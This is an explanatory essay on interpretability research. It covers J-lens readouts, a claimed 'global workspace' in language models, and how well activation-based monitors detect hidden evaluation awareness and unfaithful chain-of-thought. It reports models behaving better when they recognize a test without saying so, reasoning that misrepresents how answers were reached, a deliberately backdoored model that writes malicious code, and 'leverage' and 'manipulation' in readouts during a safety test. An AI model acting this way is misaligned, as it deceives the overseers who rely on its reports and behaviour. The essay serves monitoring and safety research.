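*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the prediction that if a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say should change how it acts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations, but that behaviour improved too.

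Other theories could also predict this improvement, since training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest in general. But after training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the readouts, and deleting their directions largely reversed the improvement. This is decent evidence that the new behaviour depended on the representations the lens decodes.

Dennett's argument supports using a mental term only as far as the predictions made with it hold. The argument also concerns the behaviour of a whole system, so it gives little support to statements about what a single layer "believes". Correct predictions about spiders and ants don't support "deliberate" either, because that word describes how rival options affect each other.

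Gurnee and colleagues define the "workspace" as the small part of what a model represents that it can report, summon on instruction, reason with and use flexibly in different tasks. They leave open whether the model experiences anything. They don't claim that a transformer has the whole architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain, in which separate processors compete to enter a workspace that broadcasts back to them.

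Elsewhere they use looser wording, referring to a model's "strategic deliberations" when words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appear during a safety test, and to "emotional reactions" when the word is "panic". "Leverage" could be part of a plan or describe a situation in the prompt, and neither requires the model to have compared two courses of action.

### What two workspace theorists accept and dispute

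Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind the word "workspace", responded with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something means that information about it has entered a workspace from which many brain processes can read. They say a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. They accept that the representations found by the J-lens meet the first requirement, and they see early signs of self-monitoring. They also consider it uncontroversial that the workspace idea has been useful for understanding language models.

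They dispute how closely the model resembles a brain:

- **Ignition.** In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden, all-or-nothing rise in brain activity. Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the paper hadn't fully demonstrated this. Gurnee and colleagues later added the experiment with blended countries, which the commentary treats as a step in that direction.
- **Capacity.** The lens seemed to find about 25 active concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 are probably aspects of the same idea, and later analyses suggested one or two ideas per layer.
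- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain regions keep information active, while a transformer's layers run once in a fixed order. The sequence of layers, and the return of each written token as input, may partly make up for this.
- **Self.** Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

They also suggested an experiment based on conditioning, in which a person or animal learns to connect two events separated by a delay. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, deleting the J-lens directions impaired the prediction when there was a gap but not when the two words were adjacent. The theory predicts this result, but it could also occur simply because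 damage impairs harder tasks more. Deleting an equally large part of the state outside the J-lens directions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Dehaene and Naccache sometimes go further than Gurnee and colleagues, who separate access to information from experience. The two neuroscientists expect the question of experience to dissolve once researchers understand the processing well enough. They also take words such as "fake" and "fraud", which appeared when Claude read fabricated search results, as evidence of a "covert deliberation space". The readout supports the weaker conclusion that Claude probably represented the results as suspicious. Nothing indicates that it weighed "fake" against "genuine".

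In another commentary in the collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has produced in language models. But they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, and they have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "workspace" alone which of these claims someone is making.

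### Two ways to misread a readout

These differences matter when someone uses a readout to judge whether a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the readout of a model that had been deliberately trained to write malicious code. An auditor who dismissed them as noise would have missed a real warning. But the same words could appear when a user asks for help with a card trick, and treating them as evidence of intent would then lead the auditor to accuse a harmless model.

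Dalton's study of addition shows how easy it is to make either mistake. Simple probes could recover the carried digit from the Olmo model's state. Dalton then tried to change that digit in 64 pairs of problems where the change should have altered exactly one digit of the answer. A learned swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases in an early version of the model and 12.5 percent in the final one, while copying whole vectors between the problems in a pair never produced it.

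The evidence therefore doesn't show that the model "keeps track of the carry", if that means the model uses what the probes found. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the carry, because, as Dalton points out, the edits may have targeted the wrong places, or the model may spread the information over many positions.

Nanda's advice to use the J-lens to generate hypotheses, not to validate them, applies here. A method can often be wrong and still be useful for suggesting what to investigate, as long as someone tests each suggestion, but deciding whether a model is deceptive requires a method with a known, low error rate. Two studies from 2026 help estimate how high the error rate would be.

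### A test for unspoken test awareness

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better as a result. If they don't mention it, researchers can't tell directly, so it is hard to check whether a lens detects this recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, made this possible to check in one model by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, but to leave both the symbol and the test out of its written reasoning.

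They then tried to use the model's earlier state to predict whether the symbol would appear. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random case with the symbol higher than a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Median AUC on four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| J-lens, best of 22 word-based scores | 0.717 |
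| J-lens, Anthropic's score | 0.531 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| A model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

The best J-lens score ranged from 0.516, which is close to chance, to 0.821 on real user conversations. Even the median is probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of many scores and positions using the same prompts they evaluated on.

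In one set of reasoning puzzles, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make". A baseline using only this first word predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.777 for the best J-lens score.

A detector with an AUC of about 0.7 would raise many false alarms. For example, it might catch two thirds of the cases in which a model recognizes a test and wrongly flag one third of the others. If the model recognizes a test in 15 percent of conversations, close to the rate at which § appeared in the user conversations, 1,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and about 283 false ones.

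The study may also underrate the lens, because the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in nearly all answers to ordinary exam questions but in few answers to harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes wrote that such requests looked like tests. The symbol may partly track exam format, but it must also track something else, since telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated reduced the symbol's rate to below 1 percent.

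### A test for unfaithful reasoning

The lens did better in a study of unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how strongly a model's states matched selected J-lens directions at different layers and stages of the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts, so random guessing scores 0.5.

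Across five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative methods. It would still be wrong about a quarter of the time if faithful and unfaithful texts were equally common. Its scores ranged from 0.621 on biomedical questions to 0.884 on texts in which a misleading hint had determined the answer.

The classifier's result gives only limited support for reading the decoded words themselves. The classifier learned from labelled examples which directions to use, and the most useful included those for "text", "provided" and "automatically". A person who saw these words in a readout would be unlikely to conclude that the reasoning was honest. The classifier also used many layers and positions, while the comparison probes used a single layer, so some of its advantage may come from access to more of the model's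 state. Replacing the J-lens directions with an equal number of random ones would show how much the words contribute.

A more basic problem with describing the result as a view of how unfaithful reasoning develops is that, for most of the texts, the states came from a model reading another model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues took texts from several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran them through Qwen or Llama. The classifier can detect signs of unfaithfulness in a text this way, but it can't detect what the model that wrote the text was computing.

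### Better lenses and longer descriptions

Better decoders may reduce some of these errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "J++ lens" that groups similar states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. Filtering should make researchers less likely to read too much into decoded words, but it could hide a word that the model uses.

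Other tools produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They report that in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

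Sentences avoid the limits of single tokens, but they make it harder to separate the measurement from its interpretation. When a lens prints "test", a researcher has to decide whether to call it a belief, whereas a tool that writes sentences can supply the verb "believes" itself. The describing model learned to write from human text, and its further training rewards descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the vector, whether or not they are accurate. If "this looks like a test" and "the model believes this is a test" allow equally good reconstructions, the training does not favour the more cautious one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

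Anthropic has practical reasons to use such tools despite these problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking", and puts that word in quotation marks.
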